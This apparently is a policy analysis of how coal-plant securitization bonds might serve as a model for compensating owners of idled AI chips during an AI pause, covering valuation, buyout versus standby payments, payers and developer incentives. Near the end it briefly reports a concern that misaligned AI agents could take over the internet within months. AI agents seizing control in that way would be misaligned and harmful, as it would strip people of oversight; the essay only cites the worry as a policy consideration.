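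Fuel is also a recurring expense, unlike a plant closure. If a utility sold a bond of this size every three years, customers would eventually be repaying two or three at once. They would pay an average of $372 million a year to postpone an average of $307 million a year in fuel costs, while still paying for the fuel they were currently using. IEEFA's *Time to put the brakes on Dominion’s fuel cost securitizations* (2026) argues that spreading the payments hides how much gas-fired power costs. The gas plants also keep running, so there are no savings from cheaper replacement power to offset the interest.

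### What workers received at San Juan

PNM's bonds included $20 million for severance and training and nearly $20 million for the three state funds, of which $12.1 million was for displaced workers. Customers will pay about $1.90 by 2048 for each dollar of this aid, because they pay interest on it for almost 25 years.

The state was slow to distribute its share. About 450 people lost their jobs from 2020 onward, many of them from the Navajo Nation, according to KUNM's *After long wait, money starts to roll out for former employees* (2023). The law's one-year limit for the process ran out amid legal challenges and the pandemic (KUNM, 2023). PNM's delay in selling the bonds cannot explain the whole wait, because the company paid the state funds in advance in July 2022.

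New Mexico's governor signed a bill on March 30, 2023, that made more workers eligible for help, according to the state Department of Workforce Solutions' *Workforce Solutions prepares to assist dislocated workers* (2023). The state paid out the first money that July, about ten months after the plant closed.

The department later offered direct payments of $20,000 to former employees of the plant, the mine and two contractors. It began taking applications in Farmington on May 2, apparently in 2024. The Tri-City Record reported that it received 404 applications and had soon delivered more than 350 checks. The payments totaled more than $7 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Over $7 million paid out to displaced workers*. By then the fund held $27 million because the legislature had added money, the Tri-City Record reported. Taxpayers therefore appear to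 have provided more than half of the fund, which suggests the amount in the bonds was too small.

The state's labor secretary, Sarita Nair, said 94% of the workers still lived in the area. That figure probably comes from people who applied in person in Farmington, which workers who had moved away were less likely to do. It also doesn't show how many found jobs at similar pay. Workers who had not retired could next choose between a one-time payment for lost wages and up to two years of support for training, according to the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *Training and apprenticeship programs available to displaced workers*. For workers laid off in 2020, this help came years after they lost their jobs.

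Colorado's early bill would have set aid at 15% of the savings from refinancing. Sanzillo objected that a family's needs have nothing to do with those savings. At Michigan's Karn plant, the estimated saving fell from $124 million to about $30 million before the bond sale, so Colorado's formula would have cut aid there from $18.6 million to about $4.5 million. Colorado's final act dropped the formula and lets the commission decide the amount. Sanzillo also criticized the early bill for leaving out coal miners, whom New Mexico included.

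### Replacing a town's taxes

In Pueblo, Colorado, Xcel promised payments in place of taxes as part of the settlement over Comanche 3. These payments do not depend on a bond sale. In January 2024 the Pueblo Innovative Energy Solutions Advisory Committee estimated them at $15.9 million a year for ten years after the unit closes. The committee compared this with the roughly $31 million the county collected in 2021 from Xcel and the unit's two other owners, CORE and Holy Cross.

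That comparison overstates the gap, because the $31 million also includes taxes on Comanche 1 and 2 and Xcel's other property. Xcel paid a little over $15 million in taxes on Comanche 3, so the payments it has promised roughly cover its own share. The two other owners paid nearly $5.9 million a year and have promised nothing.

New York spreads this cost more widely. When a power plant closes, the state uses its budget to replace a declining share of the taxes towns lose, starting at 80% in the first year and ending after five years. Sanzillo prefers this model because the payments are based on measured losses and come from taxpayers across the state. Pueblo's arrangement lasts twice as long, but both give a town only limited time to find new revenue.

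New solar farms would not replace the lost jobs and taxes. The Pueblo committee estimated that one solar farm would bring five to ten jobs and $1.7 million a year in taxes, while Comanche 3 directly employs 77 people. Xcel's ten payments would total about $159 million, less than a fifth of the $845 million in taxes that the unit would have generated by 2070. After those ten payments end, the committee expects Xcel's yearly payments to the county to drop to about $7.1 million unless there is new development.

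## What a buyout of idle AI compute would have to pay for

When a commission approves bonds for a coal plant, it gets the plant's undepreciated balance from the utility's regulated accounts. No regulator keeps such accounts for AI chips, so a law that compensated compute owners during an AI pause would have to establish which chips the pause had idled and how much their owners had lost.

### Which chips a pause would idle

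The narrowest pause would stop only large training runs, the long computations that produce a new frontier model. Developers also use chips for research experiments and for inference, or running finished models for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, found that final training runs took a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Halting those runs would idle few chips, and most of those could move to experiments or inference. The move would probably be quick, since customers had already taken all the on-demand capacity in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

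A ban that also covered experiments would idle far more computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, so such a ban would have idled roughly 60% of its computing unless the company found another use for it.

A government could instead cap the total computing that developers use for frontier models, including inference. If it set the cap at current use, chips already running would still earn income, and the only losses would be on chips still on order. If it set the cap at half of current use, the displaced chips would move to other work, such as smaller models, scientific computing or ranking advertisements. Epoch AI points out that the top AI labs do not use much of the world's AI compute, so the market for other work is large. But the displaced chips would compete with the chips already doing that work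 and lower rental prices for all of them. Owners not subject to the cap would therefore lose money too, and legislators would have to decide whether those owners could claim compensation.

Shutting whole facilities would stop all their work, including ordinary cloud services. Owners could try to move the chips elsewhere, but a modern AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for older racks. Many existing data centers could not house modern AI racks without extensive refitting (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*). The buildings and power connections would also stop producing income. The paper puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power infrastructure.

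### How much the owners have invested

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). All the ratepayer-backed bonds sold since 1997 total about $84 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some of Amazon's spending has nothing to do with AI, but buying out even a modest part of this equipment would cost more than anything the bonds have financed.

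Ownership is concentrated. Those four companies and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates.

The companies have also promised to spend much more. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. These cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity. If a law paid only for installed chips, Alphabet would still owe its suppliers for equipment it might not be allowed to use. A buyout could more easily leave out investment that a company has planned but not committed to, because the company still has the money and loses only the profit it hoped to make.

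### Four measures of the loss

**Book value**, the purchase price minus depreciation so far, is the closest equivalent to a coal plant's undepreciated balance. But a commission decides how fast a utility depreciates its plants, while a technology company estimates the lives of its own chips, subject to audit. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened most of its own to five and a half. Two years after purchase, a $100 billion fleet would have a book value of $60 billion with a five-year life, $63.6 billion with Meta's five and a half years, and $66.7 billion with Alphabet's six.

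Cooper thinks such differences can be legitimate, since companies plan to replace their equipment at different times. Even so, book value doesn't measure what a chip is worth today. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes that a chip bought at the peak of a shortage stays on the books at a higher cost than an identical chip bought a year later.

**Resale value** avoids relying on the company's estimates, but there is no good market price to use because few used AI chips are resold. Even rental deals are mostly private, and lenders have no good reference for a chip's future value, according to SemiAnalysis. Public rents change quickly. A one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Tunguz (2026) reported in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* that rents for the newer B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95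 an hour in six weeks that spring.

The size of a claim would depend on the source of the price as well as the date. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A claim based on advertised prices would have been 29% higher than one based on actual rentals. News of a coming pause would also lower the price of the affected chips, so a law using resale value would need a valuation date before the announcement.

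**Debt owed** is easier to document, because the amount is in the loan contracts. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) and other assets, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. But the big technology companies paid for most of their earlier equipment from cash flow. A buyout that repaid only debt would return most of the investment of a company that had borrowed heavily and nothing to one that had paid cash.

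Debt also makes it harder to decide whom to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the terms on which investors committed $34.5 billion that year to AI XPV Platform, a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Once fully drawn, two portions of the debt, $24 billion at 5.75% and $4.5 billion at 8.5%, would cost almost $1.8 billion a year in interest, whether or not the chips were running. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the deal, has agreed to cover up to $29 billion of lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

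If Anthropic had to keep paying rent during a pause, it would bear the loss. If the pause released it from the lease, the loss would fall on AI XPV Platform, its lenders and Broadcom. A law that compensated each of them separately could pay for the same chips several times. It would be simpler to pay the company that owns the chips and require it to put the money toward its debts first. Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* observes that lenders have priced these loans mainly on the customer's credit and the length of its contract. A pause could cancel that contract, so lenders would care a lot about being repaid first.

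**Lost profit** is the closest measure of what owners would give up, but also the easiest to inflate. Rajgopal points out that outsiders cannot see how much cash a chip generates inside a company, and that managers' forecasts tend to be optimistic. It is also hard to separate the chip's share of earnings from that of the software, data and engineers used with it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. If an owner projected similar growth over a two-year pause, its claim would far exceed the cost of the equipment. Coal bonds avoid this problem because they repay the utility's capital but not its future return.

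The most workable starting point for valuing compute is probably its audited purchase price, depreciated over the useful life each company assumed before anyone proposed the pause. An independent auditor could then deduct whatever the chips earned in other work. If the useful life weren't fixed in advance, companies would have a reason to change their estimates once they knew which kind of payment was coming. A longer life leaves more book value for a buyer to pay, while a shorter one increases the depreciation an owner can claim for each idle year.

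Under a cap, the government could also ask owners to bid the lowest payment they would accept to switch chips off. The bids would reveal more about owners' real losses than any accounting rule. But five companies hold most of the chips, so there might be too little competition to keep the bids low.

### A $100 billion example

The calculation below follows the utility revenue formula, without operating costs or taxes:

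**claim = depreciation during the pause + (return × balance at the start of each paused year) − income from other work**

Suppose a compute owner buys $100 billion of chips with a five-year life, and a two-year pause starts on the day it installs them. Depreciation is $20 billion a year, or $40 billion over the pause. An 8% return on the opening balance is $8 billion in the first year, on $100 billion, and $6.4 billion in the second, on $80 billion. The owner's claim for depreciation and return is $54.4 billion, and it still has chips with a book value of $60 billion.

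The 8% is within the range of interest rates on Anthropic's chip financing, although shareholders would normally want more than lenders. Each additional percentage point adds $1.8 billion in lost profit. An owner who persuaded the government that it would have earned 20% could claim $76 billion.

| Fleet bought for $100 billion, paused for two years | Depreciation | Return at 8% | Income from other work | Claim |
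|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, five-year life | $40.0 billion | $14.4 billion | – | $54.4 billion |
| New chips, six-year life | $33.3 billion | $14.7 billion | – | $48.0 billion |
| New chips, three-year life | $66.7 billion | $13.3 billion | – | $80.0 billion |
| Two-year-old chips, five-year life | $40.0 billion | $8.0 billion | – | $48.0 billion |
| Four-year-old chips, five-year life | $20.0 billion | $1.6 billion | – | $21.6 billion |
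| New chips, half of them in other work at 60% of normal income | $40.0 billion | $14.4 billion | $16.3 billion | $38.1 billion |
| New chips that work two years longer after the pause | – | $16.0 billion | – | $16.0 billion |

Income here means what is left after operating costs. In the reuse case, owners find other uses for half the chips, but at lower rents because many owners are looking at once. If the law reduced the buyout payment by every dollar the chips earned, owners would gain nothing by finding other uses, so it would make sense to let them keep part of those earnings.

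Four-year-old chips have only one year of depreciation left, so the formula pays nothing for the second year of the pause, even though the owner might lose income that year. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that the hardware physically lasts seven to nine years and that Google retired one model nine years after its launch.

The same durability weakens the claim for new chips. If a chip would have become obsolete after five years regardless, two idle years use up two-fifths of its life. But if it could work two years longer, the owner receives the same income later and loses only the return during the wait, which is $8 billion a year. The claim then drops from $54.4 billion to $16 billion.

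Real losses would probably be somewhere in between. Zeoli notes that a GPU earns most of its money early, and idle chips fall behind newer ones. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that global capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of raw computing could support much more agent work. But H100 rents rose through much of 2026 even as better chips arrived. A pause that also stopped chipmakers from delivering new chip models would slow obsolescence further.

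The $100 billion also leaves out buildings and power equipment, which would add about $46 billion of assets based on Van Nieuwerburgh's cost shares. Assuming a 25-year life, leaving them unused for two years would add about $11 billion to the claim. Most of that would be return on capital rather than depreciation, because buildings depreciate slowly.

A full shutdown would involve far more than one such fleet. If the four big companies spent 65% of their 2026 budgets on chips and related equipment, idling that year's purchases for two years would produce claims of about $260 billion. The 65% figure is the share Alphabet reported for its technical infrastructure in the third quarter.

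### Why idling chips frees so little money

Closing the $433 million coal plant from the first section saved $14 per megawatt-hour, because wind power cost less than the plant's fuel and upkeep. The savings could help repay the bonds.

An AI data center costs little to run compared with what it costs to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion in up-front spending for a typical one-gigawatt facility and $0.9 billion a year in operating costs. Epoch puts the total at about $8.5 billion a year when the up-front cost is spread over the equipment's life, including a return on the investment. Operating costs are only about 11% of that total, compared with 62% for the coal plant. Under Epoch's assumptions about electricity use and prices, power accounts for around $0.6 billion of the $0.9 billion. Some of the rest, such as property tax, would continue even if the chips were off.

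An owner needs $8.5 billion of revenue a year to break even. If a pause removed all of it, the owner would avoid at most $0.9 billion of costs and be at least $7.6 billion short. A profitable owner would lose its profit as well. The owner's customers would save what they had been spending on AI but lose the service, which they presumably valued at more than its price. A coal plant's customers face no such loss as long as the replacement power is reliable.

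Low operating costs also mean that few chips are worth switching off voluntarily. A company that overpaid for its chips should keep running them as long as rents cover electricity and upkeep, even if it never recovers the purchase price. By contrast, closing a coal plant that has become too expensive to run leaves someone better off.

Stopping new construction would leave the companies with much larger amounts of unspent cash. Fitzgerald expects the four biggest spenders to invest about $1 trillion in 2027. But the companies expect these investments to earn more than they cost, so giving them up would save money only if the companies are wrong. A pause could be well worth its price if it lowered the risk of a disaster, but that benefit would not generate cash to repay investors.

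### Buying the chips or paying owners to wait

A government could buy the idle compute outright, or it could pay the owner to keep it on standby for as long as the pause lasted. The buyout resembles securitization, while standby payments, which include a return, resemble a regulatory asset.

Private contracts already contain versions of both. Google backs the rent at Lake Mariner, a data center for Anthropic's chips. If the tenant, Fluidstack, defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment toward the project's debt. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy unsold capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave through early 2032, in a $6.3 billion deal. These agreements protect lenders against missed payments or a lack of customers. Whether they would cover a government-ordered halt depends on their terms.

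The table compares the two approaches for the $100 billion fleet in present value, using a 5% rate to illustrate the government's borrowing cost. A buyout costs the full $100 billion, minus whatever the government later gets for the chips.

| Length of the pause | Standby payments | Buyout, chips resold at book value | Buyout, chips worthless afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $26.7 billion | $23.8 billion | $100 billion |
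| Two years | $50.6 billion | $45.6 billion | $100 billion |
| Four years | $91.1 billion | $83.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Five years | $108.0 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |

If the chips hold their book value, the buyout is always cheaper because the government borrows at 5% instead of paying the owner 8%, the same saving that coal bonds produce. But the government also takes on the risk that the chips become obsolete. After a two-year pause, it would need to sell them for at least $54.5 billion for the buyout to cost less than standby payments. If they sold for only $30 billion, the buyout would cost $72.8 billion, about $22 billion more than standby payments.

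Standby payments therefore suit a short halt better, especially if owners are likely to restart the same machines. The owner keeps its sites, staff and power connections ready, but it also keeps the chips, so someone has to check that it is not using them. A buyout suits a permanent halt better because it gives the government control of the hardware. If the government then destroyed the chips to make the halt harder to reverse, it would lose their resale value and pay the full $100 billion.

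Bonds suit a buyout better than standby payments because the amount is known on the day of the sale, as with a coal plant. The total cost of standby payments depends on when the pause ends. A government could still borrow a fixed maximum for them, such as the $54.4 billion for two years, and issue more bonds if it extended the pause.

The government could also start with standby payments and keep an option to buy the chips later at book value. If it bought them after two years, the payments and purchase would have a combined present value of about $105 billion, which is $5 billion more than buying the whole fleet on the first day. But if the pause ended within those two years, the government would not have to buy the chips.

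## Who would repay bonds issued for an AI pause

No published plan for an AI pause appears to use ratepayer-backed bonds, and few mention compensation at all, so applying the coal bonds to AI is a thought experiment. The main difficulty is who would repay the bonds. A utility's customers will almost certainly still be buying electricity in 15 years, but a pause could shut down the AI business whose customers would have to repay the bonds.

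### Existing proposals for a pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the closest thing to a compensation plan. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above a set size and put every large group of AI chips under inspection. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep them in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidized electricity. The paper adds that the US government could seize chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it compensates the owner.

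The compensation payments are mainly for small owners. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for bringing in groups of 16 to 100 H100 chips, but do not list them as a tool for groups of 10,000 or more. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centers could stay privately owned and keep running older models. In their passages on compensation, Scher and colleagues do not give prices or say where the money would come from.

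Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. It lists prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty" for violators, but no payment to companies that comply. An earlier Senate bill from Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop only new construction, so existing chips could keep running.

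The developers' own proposals would not idle many chips either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down "does not mean halting model training". He has since suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). If a new $100 billion fleet of chips stood idle for 90 days, its owner could claim about $7 billion for depreciation and lost return. Under Amodei's plan, though, the chips could presumably keep serving users, so the loss would be much smaller.

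It is uncertain whether the US Constitution would require the government to pay compensation for a pause. The Takings Clause requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and seizing chips would clearly fall under it. Ilya Somin argued in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that a separate Sanders plan to take shares in AI companies would violate the clause. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, agreed.

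A pause would leave the chips with their owners, so courts would use different tests. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that a regulation automatically counts as a taking if it removes "all economically beneficial use" of the property. Otherwise, courts weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether it resembles a seizure. A pause would probably not meet the first test if owners could still run older models or rent out their chips. The government also has more freedom to act without paying in an emergency. Musser was writing about trade secrets, and courts have rarely applied these tests to anything like a pause. Still, Congress could probably order at least a limited pause without owing compensation, so paying it would be mainly a political choice.

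### Fifteen years of payments for a two-year pause

The owner of a new $100 billion fleet could claim $54.4 billion for a two-year pause. If the government borrowed that amount on the first day at 5% over 15 years, the payments would be $5.24 billion a year, or $78.6 billion in all. After five years, when the owner had fully depreciated the chips, $40.5 billion of the debt would remain. Even if the hardware lasted nine years, $26.6 billion would remain when it wore out.

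A five-year bond would match the chips' accounting life and save $15.8 billion of interest, but it would cost $12.6 billion a year.

Scher and colleagues think a pause might have to last for decades. In that case the chips would be worthless afterward, and their owners would have lost the full $100 billion. Repaying that over 15 years would cost $9.6 billion a year, and the pause might still be in force after the last payment.

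The 5% rate assumes that investors trust the repayment about as much as they trust a utility's charge. If they wanted 8%, the payment on the $54.4 billion would rise to $6.4 billion a year, increasing the total paid over 15 years by $16.7 billion. The legal protections behind the bonds would be worth roughly that increase.

### Replacing the bonds' protections

Utility customers are captive, but AI users can switch providers, run an openly available model on their own computers or do without AI. Investors would therefore have to rely on the government's power to tax.

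The draft treaty's chip register is the nearest substitute for a utility's regulated accounts. It would list the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and be updated every 90 days. It would not record what the chips cost, so Congress would have to add an audit and a way to settle disputes before the bond sale.

Arbitration might work for compensation claims. According to Musser, the Supreme Court accepted a system in which pesticide companies had to arbitrate disputes over the value of their trade secrets before going to court. But a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law that gave companies no way to claim compensation.

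Making the charge non-bypassable is harder. If the government charged only domestic providers, customers would buy from foreign ones. It could instead charge the customers, as a sales tax does, no matter where the provider is located. That would reach most large companies, but a multinational could still buy AI through a foreign subsidiary.

Export controls would help by limiting what foreign providers could offer. Converge Digest reports that the data center bill would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make a halt effective even if some countries refused to join. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the draft treaty does not oblige members to enforce the ban on outsiders. Members would only have to assist reasonable measures or not impede them, so some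 foreign supply could survive.

The true-up causes the most trouble, because raising the charge can drive customers away. Suppose US buyers spend $150 billion a year on AI services, and each percentage point of a levy drives away 2% of those sales:

**levy income = levy rate × sales × (1 − 2 × levy rate)**

Both inputs are only illustrative. The table shows the levy needed to raise $5.24 billion a year if the pause also reduces sales.

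| Yearly sales before the levy | Levy needed if no buyers leave | Levy needed if 2% of sales leave per point |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| $75 billion | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| $30 billion | 17.5% | No rate raises enough |

With $30 billion of sales, the levy can raise at most $3.75 billion, at a rate of 25%. A higher rate would lose more revenue from departing buyers than it gained from those who stayed. On these assumptions, the true-up stops working once sales fall below about $42 billion. In the utility example, a 10% drop in sales eventually raised the charge by only 11%.

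The state pledge would also need a substitute, because the constitutional clause that bars states from impairing contracts does not apply to Congress. Bondholders could still sue the federal government for breach of contract, and few investors expect it to default, so a federal promise would probably be strong enough.

The pause would be much less secure than the debt, because the draft treaty lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice. If the pause collapsed after one year, the public would still owe 14 more years of payments on bonds sold for two years of idling. The government could limit the debt by borrowing in stages, after inspectors confirmed that the chips had stood idle. It would then have borrowed about $28 billion by the time the pause collapsed, instead of $54.4 billion.

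### Possible payers

The table compares four ways to raise money for the $54.4 billion claim. It assumes about 130 million US households and 4 trillion kilowatt-hours of annual electricity sales.

| Payer | Cost | Would the income survive a pause? | Could payers escape abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | About $40 per household a year | Yes | Rarely |
| Buyers of AI services | 3.5% of $150 billion in sales | Only if most services kept running | Yes, unless the levy followed the buyer |
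| Electricity customers | 0.13 cents per kilowatt-hour | Mostly | Households no, some industry yes |
| Developers, through a fund | $9.8 billion a year for five years beforehand | It would not need to | Yes, by buying and using chips elsewhere |

If taxpayers repaid the debt, the government would hardly need anything like a ratepayer-backed bond. It could sell ordinary Treasury bonds, probably at a lower interest rate, with no issuing company, special charge or true-up. Taxes also suit a pause because one that lowered the risk of a catastrophe would benefit everyone, including the people still paying for it in year 15.

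The political objection is that the public would be paying some of the world's richest companies. The companies could also claim far more than the amount in the example. Repaying the $260 billion estimated for idling the four biggest spenders' 2026 purchases would cost each household roughly $190 a year.

A levy would put the cost on people who use AI. It could repay the bonds if the pause stopped only training, since developers would keep earning money from finished models. But if competition kept developers from passing the levy on to customers, they would be repaying their own compensation.

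In 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. RCR Wireless' *US government to take 15% cut of AI chip sales to China* estimates that this could raise up to $2 billion a year, but that is less than two-fifths of what the bonds would require. The income also depends on selling more chips abroad, which a pause would probably restrict.

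Bond investors would be most familiar with repayment by electricity customers. A household using 658 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about 86 cents. But many of these customers have no connection to the chips, while a coal plant's customers at least used its power for years. Fortune (2026) described a nationwide backlash against data centers over fears of rising electricity prices. Asking these households to pay for idle data centers would be very hard to defend.

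Electricity customers are more plausible payers for power plants and lines that utilities built to serve data centers. If a pause left this equipment unused, the utility would already have its undepreciated balance in its regulated accounts. A law as broad as Michigan's might let the utility refinance that balance. The commission would still have to decide whether the data centers' owners should pay first.

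A fund that developers paid into beforehand would not depend on anyone's income during the pause. The government could collect the money when companies bought chips, because few manufacturers make them. The contributions in the table would grow to $54.4 billion in five years if the fund earned 5%. Developers would pay at first and would probably pass some of the cost on to AI users.

The fund might not have five years to grow. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a large group of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. After one year, the fund would hold only 18% of the claim. The government could borrow the rest and repay it from later contributions, which would depend on the industry recovering. A prepaid fund backed by ordinary federal borrowing still looks more workable than a copy of the utility charge.

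### Whether compensation would make developers readier to pause

Developers who say they might slow down have mostly asked for assurance about their rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Weeks later he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

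Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem to a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated. To see how compensation changes this, suppose two developers each own a new $100 billion fleet. If only one pauses for two years, it loses $200 billion of future profit to the other. The table shows one developer's gain or loss compared with neither pausing.

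| Developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause without compensation | −$54.4 billion | −$254.4 billion |
| Pause with full compensation | $0 | −$200 billion |
| Continue | +$200 billion | $0 |

Compensation does not change the better choice. Whatever the rival does, the developer is $200 billion better off continuing than accepting a compensated pause.

Compensation helps mainly once verification and enforcement ensure that neither developer can continue while the other stops. The developers can then compare a joint pause with no pause. Compensation removes the $54.4 billion that a joint pause would otherwise cost each of them, so even a modest concern about safety could persuade them to agree.

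Even in a joint pause, a leading developer could lose more than the use of its chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to go public. That figure is the possible revenue of a whole market, not a forecast of Anthropic's profit, but a company that hopes to win even a small part of it has much more to lose than the return on its equipment. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list profit and competition among the obstacles to a slowdown. They also report that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

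Repayment would appeal most to developers that had fallen behind or bought too many chips, since they would have less to gain by continuing. But it is most important to persuade the leaders to pause. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a leader could still lose ground if the rules left rivals other ways to catch up. He says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. He has an interest in presenting the company that way, but if he is right, some developers will accept losses without compensation.

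Governments could also compensate developers with something other than money. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, describes access to nuclear power as a sort of compensation for countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The equivalent in AI might be permission to keep selling existing models, which would preserve much of a developer's income and reduce the compensation the public had to pay.

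### Whether it would encourage them to build more

Promising compensation before a pause would make new chips a safer purchase. Suppose a developer is considering a $10 billion order and sees a 30% chance that a two-year pause will start as soon as the chips arrive. A pause would cost it $5.4 billion, so the expected loss is $1.6 billion. Full compensation would remove that loss, while 80% compensation would reduce it to $0.3 billion, enough to discourage only the least promising orders. As with coal plants, though, owners who expected only partial payment would have more reason to resist a pause.

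With a cut-off date, companies would still face the full $1.6 billion expected loss on any chips bought after it. Announcing the date in advance would encourage them to rush in orders. On September 3, 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the proposed pause as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. If a bill like that paid for every chip owned on the day it became law, companies could keep buying throughout the debate. Setting the cut-off no later than the day of the announcement would prevent this.

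The government could also pay only after inspectors had verified that chips were idle. Owners would then have a reason to declare their chips, since they would receive nothing for hidden ones. It would also help with the rivalry, because developers want proof that others have stopped. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a coordinated system for checking this, according to *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026). Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access to the chips at first, because secure remote monitoring is probably two to five years away.

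AI development could continue even if chips sit idle. ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that if a government banned new data centers, AI companies would redirect the money and talent to building superintelligence in other ways. They could use compensation for idle chips the same way.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a two-year pause, developers could afterward train an equally capable model with one-ninth of the computing. To avoid the risk of paying for this progress with public money, the government would have to make payment depend on a halt to research on algorithms as well.
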